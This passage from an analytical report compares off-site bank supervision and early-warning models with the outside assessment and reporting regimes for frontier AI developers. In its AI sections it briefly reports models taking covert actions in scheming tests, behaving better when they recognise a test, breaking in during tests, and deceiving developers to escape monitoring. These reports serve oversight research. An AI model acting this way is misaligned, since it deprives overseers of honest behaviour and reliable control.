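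The change in grading may not have a clear starting date either. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the two agencies adopted standards directing examiners to focus on material financial risks. Examiners may therefore have begun grading differently months before the FFIEC finished revising the definitions.

Some models use examiners' opinions as inputs, and these would change along with the labels. The FFIEC asked in May whether a poor management grade should be rare at a bank whose other grades are all satisfactory. If examiners start to give such grades only rarely, the "management worse than composite" input will identify fewer banks, and its old weight may no longer be right for those banks.

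Analysts could keep results comparable by also testing the models on an outcome that the revision does not redefine, such as later loan losses or a fall in capital below a fixed level. These outcomes take longer to appear, and measuring them depends on banks reporting honestly. Examiners could also record a grade under both definitions for a year or two. This would show how many banks are downgraded under the old definition but not the new one, and supervisors could then follow those banks to see whether they get into trouble.

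## What supervisors do when a bank is flagged

Even an accurate early warning model is of little use if supervisors review flagged banks late or carelessly, or if the reviews never lead to action.

### The FDIC case manager's review

The FDIC's computer system assigns each bank on the agency's quarterly Offsite Review List to a reviewer, usually the bank's case manager. As the FDIC OIG described the process in 2009, the reviewer judges how much risk the bank poses and whether the risk is rising or falling, then records a plan for dealing with it. The reviewer can recommend stepping up supervision before the next examination, changing the bank's rating, or waiting. A more senior manager must approve the review. If another agency supervises the bank and its risk seems likely to change much over the next year, the reviewer also discusses the plan with that agency.

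Supervisors had to complete and approve a review within three and a half months of the Call Report date. In the earlier example of a borrower who stopped paying on 5 June, the report for 30 September was the first to show the loan as past due. If that report put the bank on the list, supervisors might not finish the review until mid-January, seven months after the missed payment.

### The Federal Reserve's watch list

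The Federal Reserve's watch list consists of state member banks whose composite ratings still suggest they are viable but whose SR-SABR letter grade is a D or an F. Staff at the regional Reserve Banks get the list each quarter, with a schedule showing which figures made each bank look weak.

For a small bank, Reserve Bank staff must write a review if any of these conditions holds:

- The bank's SR-SABR rating is worse than in the previous quarter.
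- The rating is the same, but the schedule shows a new cause.
- The last required review was four quarters ago.

Under the Federal Reserve's examination manual, the review should be brief and cover why the bank is on the list, how the bank has responded, how likely its finances are to get worse, whether its ratings are still accurate, and whether to bring the next examination forward. Larger banks usually need no separate review because supervisors already write about them every quarter.

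These rules are less demanding than the ones they replaced. Under the Federal Reserve's 2006 procedures, staff wrote an analysis of every listed bank each quarter. Now a bank that stays at a D for the same reasons needs only one review a year. This saves staff from repeating themselves, but they can keep a bank on the list for three quarters without having to explain why in writing.

If a review uncovers a problem, the Reserve Bank can write to the bank's managers, meet them or send examiners. It can also change a rating between examinations if it has strong evidence that the bank's condition has changed. It must then reconsider all the other ratings and explain the change in writing to the bank's directors.

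The manual's section on surveillance gives no deadline in days for a watch list review. But under the Federal Reserve's 2015 programme, staff in Washington hold a yearly discussion with each Reserve Bank about how promptly and thoroughly it has responded to surveillance results.

### What the auditors found

The FDIC OIG checked 60 of the 577 banks on the list for the end of 2007 and found that FDIC staff had followed their procedures for all 60, completing each review, recording a plan and obtaining approval.

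Its 2002 audit had looked at what the reviews led to, and the results were worse. When SCOR indicated a probable downgrade, case managers rarely did more than defer to a completed, ongoing or upcoming examination. That can be the right decision, for example when examiners are due in three weeks anyway. But if case managers nearly always defer to the examination schedule, the flags have little effect. A reviewer could also defer to the next examination and still meet every requirement that the auditors checked in the 2009 sample.

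The 2009 audit also examined whether the list included the right banks. The table combines its counts with two earlier counts by FDIC staff.

| Banks counted | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed between January 2001 and July 2008 after a rating of 1 or 2 in that period | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Fell by two or more grades from a 1 or a 2, 2002–07 | 223 | 151 (68%) |
| Held a 3 or worse in June 2005 | 472 | 283 (60%) |
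| Downgraded to a 3 or worse, 1998–2007 (SCOR alone) | 2,281 | 2,011 (88%) |

In the first two rows, a miss means the bank was not on the list in any of the four quarters before its downgrade. In the third, it means the bank was never on the list between June 2001 and March 2005. The third row may overstate the misses, because the list covers only banks rated 1 or 2, and some of the 472 banks may have been rated 3 or worse for that whole period.

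The FDIC replied that fraud had contributed to seven of the 13 missed failures, and that it had monitored an eighth bank closely through a separate programme for large institutions. Without those eight, the list had included seven of the remaining 12 failures. Excluding failures involving fraud is reasonable when judging SCOR's statistics, but less so when judging the whole monitoring programme, because the insurance fund pays for those failures too. In May 2008 the FDIC introduced its fraud screen, after studying what failures and near failures caused by fraud had in common.

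The FDIC also argued that the list was only one of its monitoring tools, so the audit could not show what the others had caught. It noted that the largest bank missing from the list had been under review through two other programmes the whole time. This was presumably IndyMac, a savings bank whose failure in July 2008 cost an estimated $8.9 billion. IndyMac was still rated 1 or 2 less than six months before it failed, so the extra monitoring had not led to an early downgrade.

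The FDIC was slow to evaluate its monitoring systems regularly. In 2005 an internal team recommended adding trends and other measures to the criteria for the list, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone had acted on the recommendation. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDIC had analysed SCOR's performance once but did not evaluate its monitoring systems routinely. The FDIC then planned to compare the models' predictions with actual results every year, but it had not done any of these comparisons by the time the inspector general's staff finished their fieldwork.

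In February 2009, the FDIC replied that it had completed a validation of SCOR in December 2008 and approved a regular validation schedule for the other systems. By then the financial crisis was well under way. The delay is hard to excuse, because the FDIC already had the old flags and the later ratings in its records.

### How BETR sets the scope of an examination

Surveillance data also affect what examiners do once they arrive. Since June 2019, the Federal Reserve has used Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR) to plan examinations of all but the very largest state member banks. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Bank Exams Tailored to Risk Process Promotes Risk-Focused Supervision* (2025) describes how BETR works at banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

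BETR has a separate model for each of ten areas of risk. Six are financial: capital, earnings, liquidity, credit, investment securities and interest rates. The other four are management, operations, fiduciary business (looking after other people's money) and compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main law against money laundering. An eleventh model, for information technology and cybersecurity, was in development in early 2025.

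Each model puts the bank in one of three classes, based on how likely the bank is to do badly in that area over the next 12 to 24 months if market conditions become unfavorable to it. The table uses the definitions in the Federal Reserve's 2019 letter introducing BETR.

| Class | Meaning | What examiners do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Bad outcomes are unlikely in any market | Follow a short set of procedures to confirm that the risk is low |
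| Moderate | Bad outcomes happen occasionally in poor markets | Follow a longer set, with independent checks in particular areas |
| High | Bad outcomes happen often in poor markets | Follow the full set, checking individual transactions and adding work if needed |

*Improved Risk Identification Helps Tailor Examinations to Banks' Risk Levels* (Bondarenko, Henderson and Nankivel, 2020) gives examples of what the credit model might use, including late loans, fast loan growth and heavy lending to farmers or property developers. One possible bad outcome is a "Texas ratio" among the worst tenth of banks. This ratio divides a bank's bad loans and foreclosed property by the tangible equity and loan-loss reserves available to absorb losses.

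The final class for each area comes from four steps:

1. The model proposes a class from the bank's figures.
2. Adjustment factors raise the class automatically if the bank meets certain criteria that the model does not capture. They set a minimum class whatever the model's result.
3. "Bump-up" rules raise it automatically if a particular figure crosses a threshold. The Federal Reserve can add these rules after a model is in use, as markets change or supervisors learn from experience.
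4. Examiners can override the result in either direction, but must give their reasons in writing.

The second and third steps work like screens, so supervisors can respond quickly to a new risk. In 2023, after several banks failed, the Federal Reserve added adjustment factors to the liquidity, securities and capital models.

Examiners might raise a class because the bank is about to change its strategy or lose key managers, or lower it because government guarantees cover part of the bank's farm loans. BETR also suggests how many hours to spend on each area, and examiners must explain any difference of 10 percent or more from the suggested total.

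The Federal Reserve bases the difference in work between the classes partly on how well each model performed on past data. The more accurately a model predicts trouble, the more examiners can safely reduce their work in low-risk areas relative to high-risk ones. This safeguard is sensible if the tests are sound and up to date. The Federal Reserve originally planned to redevelop the models every three years, but by early 2025 many were overdue, and it aimed to finish the financial ones by 2026.

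### How often examiners overruled BETR

The Federal Reserve OIG reviewed full examinations led by the New York, Kansas City and San Francisco Reserve Banks in 2022 and 2023. Examiners raised the class for credit risk in 24 percent of these examinations and lowered it in 4 percent. They usually raised it because a bank had concentrated its lending in farming or commercial property. They raised the class for liquidity in 14 percent of examinations, often because interest rates were rising.

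In 2022, the Federal Reserve told examiners to give a final class of at least moderate to certain banks with large concentrations of commercial property or land development loans. Without that instruction, examiners might have raised credit classes even more often.

Examiners raised credit classes six times as often as they lowered them, which could mean that the model was too lenient or that examiners found it easier to justify more work than less. Of the 16 staff interviewed, two had felt pressure to keep to the suggested classes. Both said the pressure was more likely when they wanted to lower a class, and one described an informal policy against doing so at their Reserve Bank. To find out whether the overrides were right, the Federal Reserve would have to compare later outcomes at banks where examiners raised the class with those at similar banks where they left it unchanged.

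The inspector general's staff also studied 18 of the examinations closely. Five were of banks with unusual business models, and in all five the examiners raised BETR's classes for some areas because they thought them too low. The models do not account for unusual businesses or new activities, such as providing banking services to cryptocurrency firms. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank had already shown how serious this limitation can be. The inspector general found no fault with the five examinations, because examiners had used their judgment, but suggested that the Federal Reserve write guidance for such cases.

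In the 18 examinations, a low-risk class did not seem to make examiners less willing to downgrade a bank or order it to fix a problem. This is reassuring, but only about the problems they found. If BETR wrongly classes a bank's lending as low risk, examiners will look at fewer loans and may never discover the mistake. One interviewee addressed this by examining different areas in depth each time, so that even low-risk areas got a closer look every few examinations. If examiners did this at every bank, the Federal Reserve could also use the results to check the low-risk classes.

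The review did not test the models' accuracy. Its findings cover only three of the 12 Reserve Banks and two of the ten areas, so the override rates may differ elsewhere.

### A formula that combines grades and ratios

With BETR and the watch list, people decide how much weight to give a model's result. The FDIC combines examiners' grades and financial ratios more formally when it calculates what small banks pay for deposit insurance. *Assessments* (2016), the rule that introduced the current approach, covers banks that generally have less than $10 billion in assets and have been federally insured for at least five years.

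The formula starts with a weighted average of the six CAMELS component grades. The table shows the weights in the 2016 rule and applies them to an invented bank.

| Component | Weight | Grade | Weight × grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Asset quality | 20% | 2 | 0.40 |
| Management | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Earnings | 10% | 2 | 0.20 |
| Liquidity | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity to market risk | 10% | 2 | 0.20 |
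| **Weighted average** | **100%** | | **2.15** |

The FDIC then combines this average with seven financial measures:

insurance rate = fixed amount + m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + m₈x₈

x₁ is the weighted average grade, and the other x's are the financial measures. Four of these also appear in the early warning models: capital, income, bad loans and foreclosed property. The other three are deposits obtained through brokers, growth in assets over the past year, and an index of how risky the bank's types of lending have been in the past. Broker deposits and growth count against a bank only above 10 percent. The m's are multipliers from a statistical model that predicts failure within three years, which the FDIC fitted to bank failures between 1986 and 2014.

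The composite rating then limits how far the ratios can move a bank's rate. Banks with a composite of 1 or 2 cannot pay more than a set maximum, and banks with a 3, 4 or 5 cannot pay less than a set minimum, which is above the lowest rate available to better-rated banks.

The FDIC's insurance pricing formula is partly statistical, but the FDIC chose the weights for the six CAMELS components by judgment, and it notes that supervisors do not use them to set composite ratings. Management has the same weight as capital, so if the 2026 revision of CAMELS leads examiners to give fewer poor management grades, some banks will pay less for insurance without becoming safer, unless the FDIC also changes the formula.

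Some banks objected to paying more because they had grown, and suggested using the grades for asset quality or market risk instead. When the FDIC replaced growth with those grades, they did not help to predict failure. This supports using both kinds of information, since growth provided information that the grades did not.

### When monitoring helped to justify fewer examinations

A monitoring system can also lead an agency to examine banks less. The clearest example is the OCC from 1975 to 1983, described in the FDIC's history of the banking crises.

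One large national bank failed in 1973 and another in 1974. After the first failure, the OCC hired the accounting firm Haskins & Sells to review its examinations. The firm's 1975 report recommended fewer comprehensive reviews of banks' assets, more reporting by banks and a computerised monitoring system. The system, which the OCC set up that year, compared each bank's ratios with those of similar banks and with fixed benchmarks.

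The OCC changed its examination procedures in 1976, mainly by extending the time between examinations from 12 months to 18. Examinations fell 47 percent, from 5,426 in 1976 to 2,886 in 1977. In the early 1980s, computer analysis of Call Reports helped justify examining banks less often and employing fewer examiners.

Bank failures rose sharply in the same years. The FDIC's history concludes that off-site monitoring was valuable for deciding where to send examiners but "not a substitute" for frequent examinations.

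This history does not prove that the cuts caused any of the failures. The OCC's first system was much cruder than SCOR or SR-SABR, so a modern model might have been a better substitute for examinations. But it would still have relied on figures that examiners were checking less often. The OCC's record mainly shows how easily an agency can start to treat a monitoring system as a way to save on examinations. The 1991 law that set minimum examination frequencies now limits how far an agency can cut them on its own, although Congress loosened that limit for more banks in 2026.

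### How supervision intensifies before a bank fails

Once supervisors recognise that a bank is in trouble, they step up their work. Correia and colleagues found that examinations of American banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 became more than twice as frequent and more than twice as long in the run-up to failure. More than 80 percent of these banks received a public enforcement action, such as an order to correct unsafe practices, before they failed, whereas only 35 percent of surviving banks ever received one.

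These figures do not show that off-site models prompted the extra work. Examiners may have found the problems themselves, and a poor rating leads to closer supervision with or without a flag. The figures also do not show that the extra work helped, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already failing.

Correia and colleagues studied the effect of strict supervision using state banks that alternate between federal and state examiners. Federal examiners tend to give lower ratings than state examiners do to banks in the same condition. Chance largely determined which of these banks were due for a federal examination when the 2008 financial crisis began.

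Banks that happened to get stricter examiners reported more losses and paid their owners much less in dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, when the average failure rate was 3.4 percent, and supervisors closed the failing ones about a year sooner. These failures cost the insurance fund less, by about 9 percent of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of about 23 percent. But banks under stricter supervision also lent less, including for types of loans that had held up fairly well in the crisis.

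The early difference lasted because supervisors soon ran short of staff. At the height of the crisis they had to concentrate on banks they had already identified as troubled, so a bank that had received a light first examination was less likely to get a thorough one later. An early warning is probably most useful just before a crisis, while supervisors still have examiners to send.

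## What AI developers report and who assesses them

Bank supervisors combine examiners' periodic judgments with quarterly Call Reports. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now subject to something resembling each. In the second half of 2026, outside assessors started or agreed to work inside two of these companies, and laws in California, New York and the European Union call for some regular reporting.

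### METR's staff at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they are. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators like these can watch a model being trained and see how the safeguards work in practice, whereas developers have mostly given outside testers finished models.

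The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a third-party evaluator, company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. It compares the six to the resident examiners at the largest banks. It uses the same comparison to justify withholding the architecture, on the grounds that examiners also work with competitors and secrets could leak.

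Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and so far only METR is in the third.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic decides a narrow study needs | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Its findings, without approval, minus redactions in agreed categories |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees | The same as in tier 2 |

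Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories. METR can tell readers how much access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. An examiner works for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss one. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any power METR has, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR, which give METR firmer publication rights than a sceptic might have expected. But Anthropic calls the arrangement voluntary, so the point about revocation still stands.

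Funding is less of a problem at METR than it might be elsewhere, because METR would pay for the embedded work it is discussing with Anthropic. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. It would prefer a pooled or government fund, but neither exists yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators.

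### What METR has published so far

METR did its published work on Anthropic under older terms, which let the company redact far more. Much of it consists of reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, long documents in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) published a review of part of the February report in May. It published reviews of two parts of the August report, on 20 October and 5 November. The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so these reviews came out 97 and 113 days after that date, whereas bank supervisors have usable Call Report results in about 60 days.

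In its October review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

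On the same day, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and received no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

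METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the redacted material could speed up other developers but accepting that METR's work is hard to verify without it. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

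CAMELS ratings are also secret, so secrecy alone does not make this arrangement weaker than bank supervision. But a public agency always sees the whole bank examination, whereas here a private nonprofit has seen the evidence and a parliamentary committee has not.

METR has also assessed several developers at once, which is closer to what bank examiners do. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one once the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose. It assessed companies rather than individual models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

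### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a defined subject.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has the largest task that OpenAI has described. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look for signs that training rewards models for undermining human control, that models attempt this in tests or in internal use, and that monitors would miss the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises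 tasks and is rewarded for success. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's publication rules for Apollo are tighter than Anthropic's. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

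Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest assignment, six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish the results for such models, which are usually a developer's most advanced. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

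*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, but it means that published findings give late warning of problems. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them.

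### Letter grades from outside

Unlike these assessors, the Future of Life Institute grades companies, and its grades are the best known. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts marks developers from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute published editions in December 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. xAI and Meta each got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each got an F.

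The panel works from public documents and what companies choose to tell it. For example, in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the outside groups that had tested its o3 model, including METR, Apollo Research and the American and British government institutes. The panel could not go into OpenAI to find out how thorough those tests had been. Like bank supervisors doing off-site monitoring, it relies on reported information, but it has no equivalent of the Call Report that banks must file.

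Graders also disagree with each other. The nonprofit SaferAI published its own ratings of risk management in July 2025. Like the institute, it ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but it placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute had placed Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. The two graders have no common definition of what they are grading, so neither ranking can be called wrong.

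No law attaches consequences to any of these opinions. A bank whose rating falls from 2 to 3 moves to the shorter examination cycle and usually pays more for deposit insurance, whether or not its managers agree with the examiners. When METR found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, the finding had no automatic consequences. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but the state's attorney general would have to bring the case.

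### What the laws require

California's SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, follows it closely. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice, safety chapter |
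|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, defined in much the same way | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Regular documents | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; a report with each new model; summaries of risk from internal use | Safety framework and model reports on the Californian pattern | Safety framework, assessed yearly; a report on each model, updated at least every six months for the most capable, with exceptions |
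| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests | Developers may redact what they publish | The AI Office must protect trade secrets; developers publish summaries where needed |
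| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published July 2025; the Commission has had power to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot repeal a statute, so this one did not by itself suspend either of the American laws.

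The Californian summaries of internal-use risk look most like a Call Report. They cover risks from models that a developer is using in-house, which may not yet be known outside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to send a summary every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies to the state in writing. A developer could propose to report every six months, and two developers could report on different dates.

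The rules on content are looser still. The law requires a summary of any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a foreseeable danger that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law does not prescribe a form, a list of figures or a method, so a developer can write a few paragraphs in its own words, whereas all banks must report loans 90 days late on the same line of a standard form.

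The public will not see individual incident reports. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders could not use it to follow any one company.

The EU's reports are fuller. Signatories must describe the model, explain their assessment of its risks and give the results of their evaluations. Updates every six months could produce a series over time, but a developer can skip one if, for instance, the model has not changed or a more capable model is about to replace it. These reports also go to officials, not to the public.

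Some developers publish more than they have to. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was 186 pages long. Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be useful, but found in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had disclosed a good deal it could have kept quiet, some of it alarming. But the report is an argument in prose, and an analyst could not calculate the same ratio from five companies' reports of this kind.

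### Figures that already exist

Developers and outside researchers have nevertheless published many measures that a supervisor might want to track. The table lists six of these measures, with one published value for each.

| Metric | A published value | Who measures it | How often | Comparable between developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research led by AI | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | The developer, using its own models as raters | No fixed interval | No |
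| Pace of improvement | 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's index | One study so far | Partly |
| Dangerous-capability tests | OpenAI's o3: 43.8% on a virology test; expert virologists: 22.1% (April 2025) | Outside researchers | Usually once per model | Yes, if tested in the same way |
| Misbehaviour in tests | o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases, and 0.4% after special training (September 2025) | Apollo Research and OpenAI | Irregularly | Rarely |
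| Security incidents | Four break-ins by Claude models during tests, disclosed July to September 2026 | The developer | As incidents come to light | No |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | The developer, or outsiders' estimates | Once per model | Yes, where disclosed |

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measures of the pace of AI development that outsiders could check, and published its own results. It estimated that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that none of the work was fully autonomous. A yearly reading would have missed most of this change. But Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the result depends on what counts as leading a piece of work. If OpenAI reported 40 percent next month, nobody could tell whether its research was more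 automated or its definition was broader. 春夏冬 notes that Anthropic intends third parties to verify these figures.

METR's estimate of the pace of improvement comes from outside Anthropic, but it varies widely with the method. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. The central estimate is 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' are.

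Results from tests of dangerous capabilities are easy to compare when one group gives every developer's models the same questions. The virology figures come from the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, which asks about practical laboratory problems. The score for o3 is long out of date, since far more capable models have replaced it, but a researcher could give each new model the same questions. Results on many other tests depend on the software around the model, which lets it run programs or search the web. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has pointed out that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports. Two developers that test their own models with their own software may therefore be measuring different things.

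A test score also does not translate directly into a level of risk. SecureBio, a research group that works to prevent biological catastrophes, reviewed the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February report. It received the unredacted text and 110 additional pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons. This conclusion is an expert judgment expressed in words, much like a bank examiner's, and reaching it took far more work than looking up a score.

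Rates of misbehaviour are harder to interpret. The 13 percent for o3 comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues, who placed models in situations designed to encourage secret rule-breaking or withholding of information. The rate depends on how strongly the situations encourage this, so a company that builds harsher tests will report worse figures for the same model. The researchers also found that models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested. A falling rate could therefore mean that a model has become more honest or that it has become better at recognising tests. Banks can also make their accounts look better before an examination, but the examination does not affect whether a loan payment was late.

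Counts of incidents depend on how hard a developer looks and how much it admits. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its four break-ins in 2026, and a company that reported none might be safer or might have looked less hard. Legal definitions will not solve this problem soon. Under SB 53, a stolen model or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt. Developers therefore need not report many of the near misses that a supervisor would most like to know about.

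Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the measure most like a balance-sheet item. It has a natural unit, and both the Californian and European rules use it to decide which models they cover. Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1, but Anthropic now treats its compute as commercially sensitive, and for many leading models the public has only outsiders' estimates. The AI Act requires developers to record the compute used for each model, so the EU's AI Office can ask for it. METR saw Anthropic's internal compute data during its eleven-week study and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the company's acceleration, which means that tracking compute alone would not have revealed it.

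## Could a warning system work for AI developers? The argument premise by premise

Suppose outside experts assess a frontier AI developer thoroughly once or twice a year. Its models and safeguards may change a good deal in between, so a supervisor who followed regularly reported figures might notice trouble sooner and send the experts back early. To work as it does for banks, with a statistical model fitted to past cases, this kind of monitoring needs six premises to be true:

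1. Developers report comparable figures often.
2. Supervisors agree on an outcome to predict.
3. There are enough past cases to learn from.
4. Past patterns will hold.
5. The figures are hard to distort.
6. Someone will act on a flag.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) makes a detailed proposal to adapt Basel III, the international rules on bank capital written after the 2008 crisis, to the models that developers use in-house. Developers would report to a government clearing house, and three scores would determine how strict a model's safeguards had to be. Mehta presents the scores as estimates to test in a pilot.

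### Comparable figures

AI developers publish many numbers, but they don't report them on a common form. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, while METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Google may have automated less of its research than Anthropic, or Google and METR may have measured different things.

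Some of the missing figures would be fairly easy to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes the lack of real-time indicators and suggests several, including the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the share of code they write, and the share of standard research tasks they can complete. It adds that many of the most informative figures are proprietary. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that regulators could already specify categories of information for developers to report. Banks' figures are comparable with one another because the law makes banks use standard forms, so the lack of a form for AI developers is not in itself a strong objection.

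A harder problem is that many of the quantities depend on judgment. Mehta's main score, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, A is how freely the model can act compared with the most autonomous system so far, and R is how many users and other systems it can reach compared with the most widely used one. A and R each range from 0 to 1. For a hypothetical model with a C of 10²⁶ operations, an assessor who sets A at 0.5 and R at 0.2 gets a score of 10²⁵, while another who sets them at 0.8 and 0.4 gets 3.2 × 10²⁵, more than three times as high.

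Another of Mehta's scores adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking a model, weighted by their independence and access. Full access counts as 1.0 and ordinary outside access as 0.2. If employees count as 0.4 for independence and outsiders as 1, 1,000 hours by employees with full access count as 400, and 1,000 hours by outsiders with ordinary access count as 200. The independence weights are made up for this example, and Mehta calls the access weights placeholders. Different weights could easily make the outsiders' hours count for more.

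Mehta proposes publishing standard tables so that any trained assessor would choose the same factors. This would help make assessments consistent, but it would not provide the check built into a bank's accounts, where assets must equal debts plus the owners' stake, so a false entry in one place needs a matching one elsewhere. Mehta concedes that AI capability has no such equation to audit.

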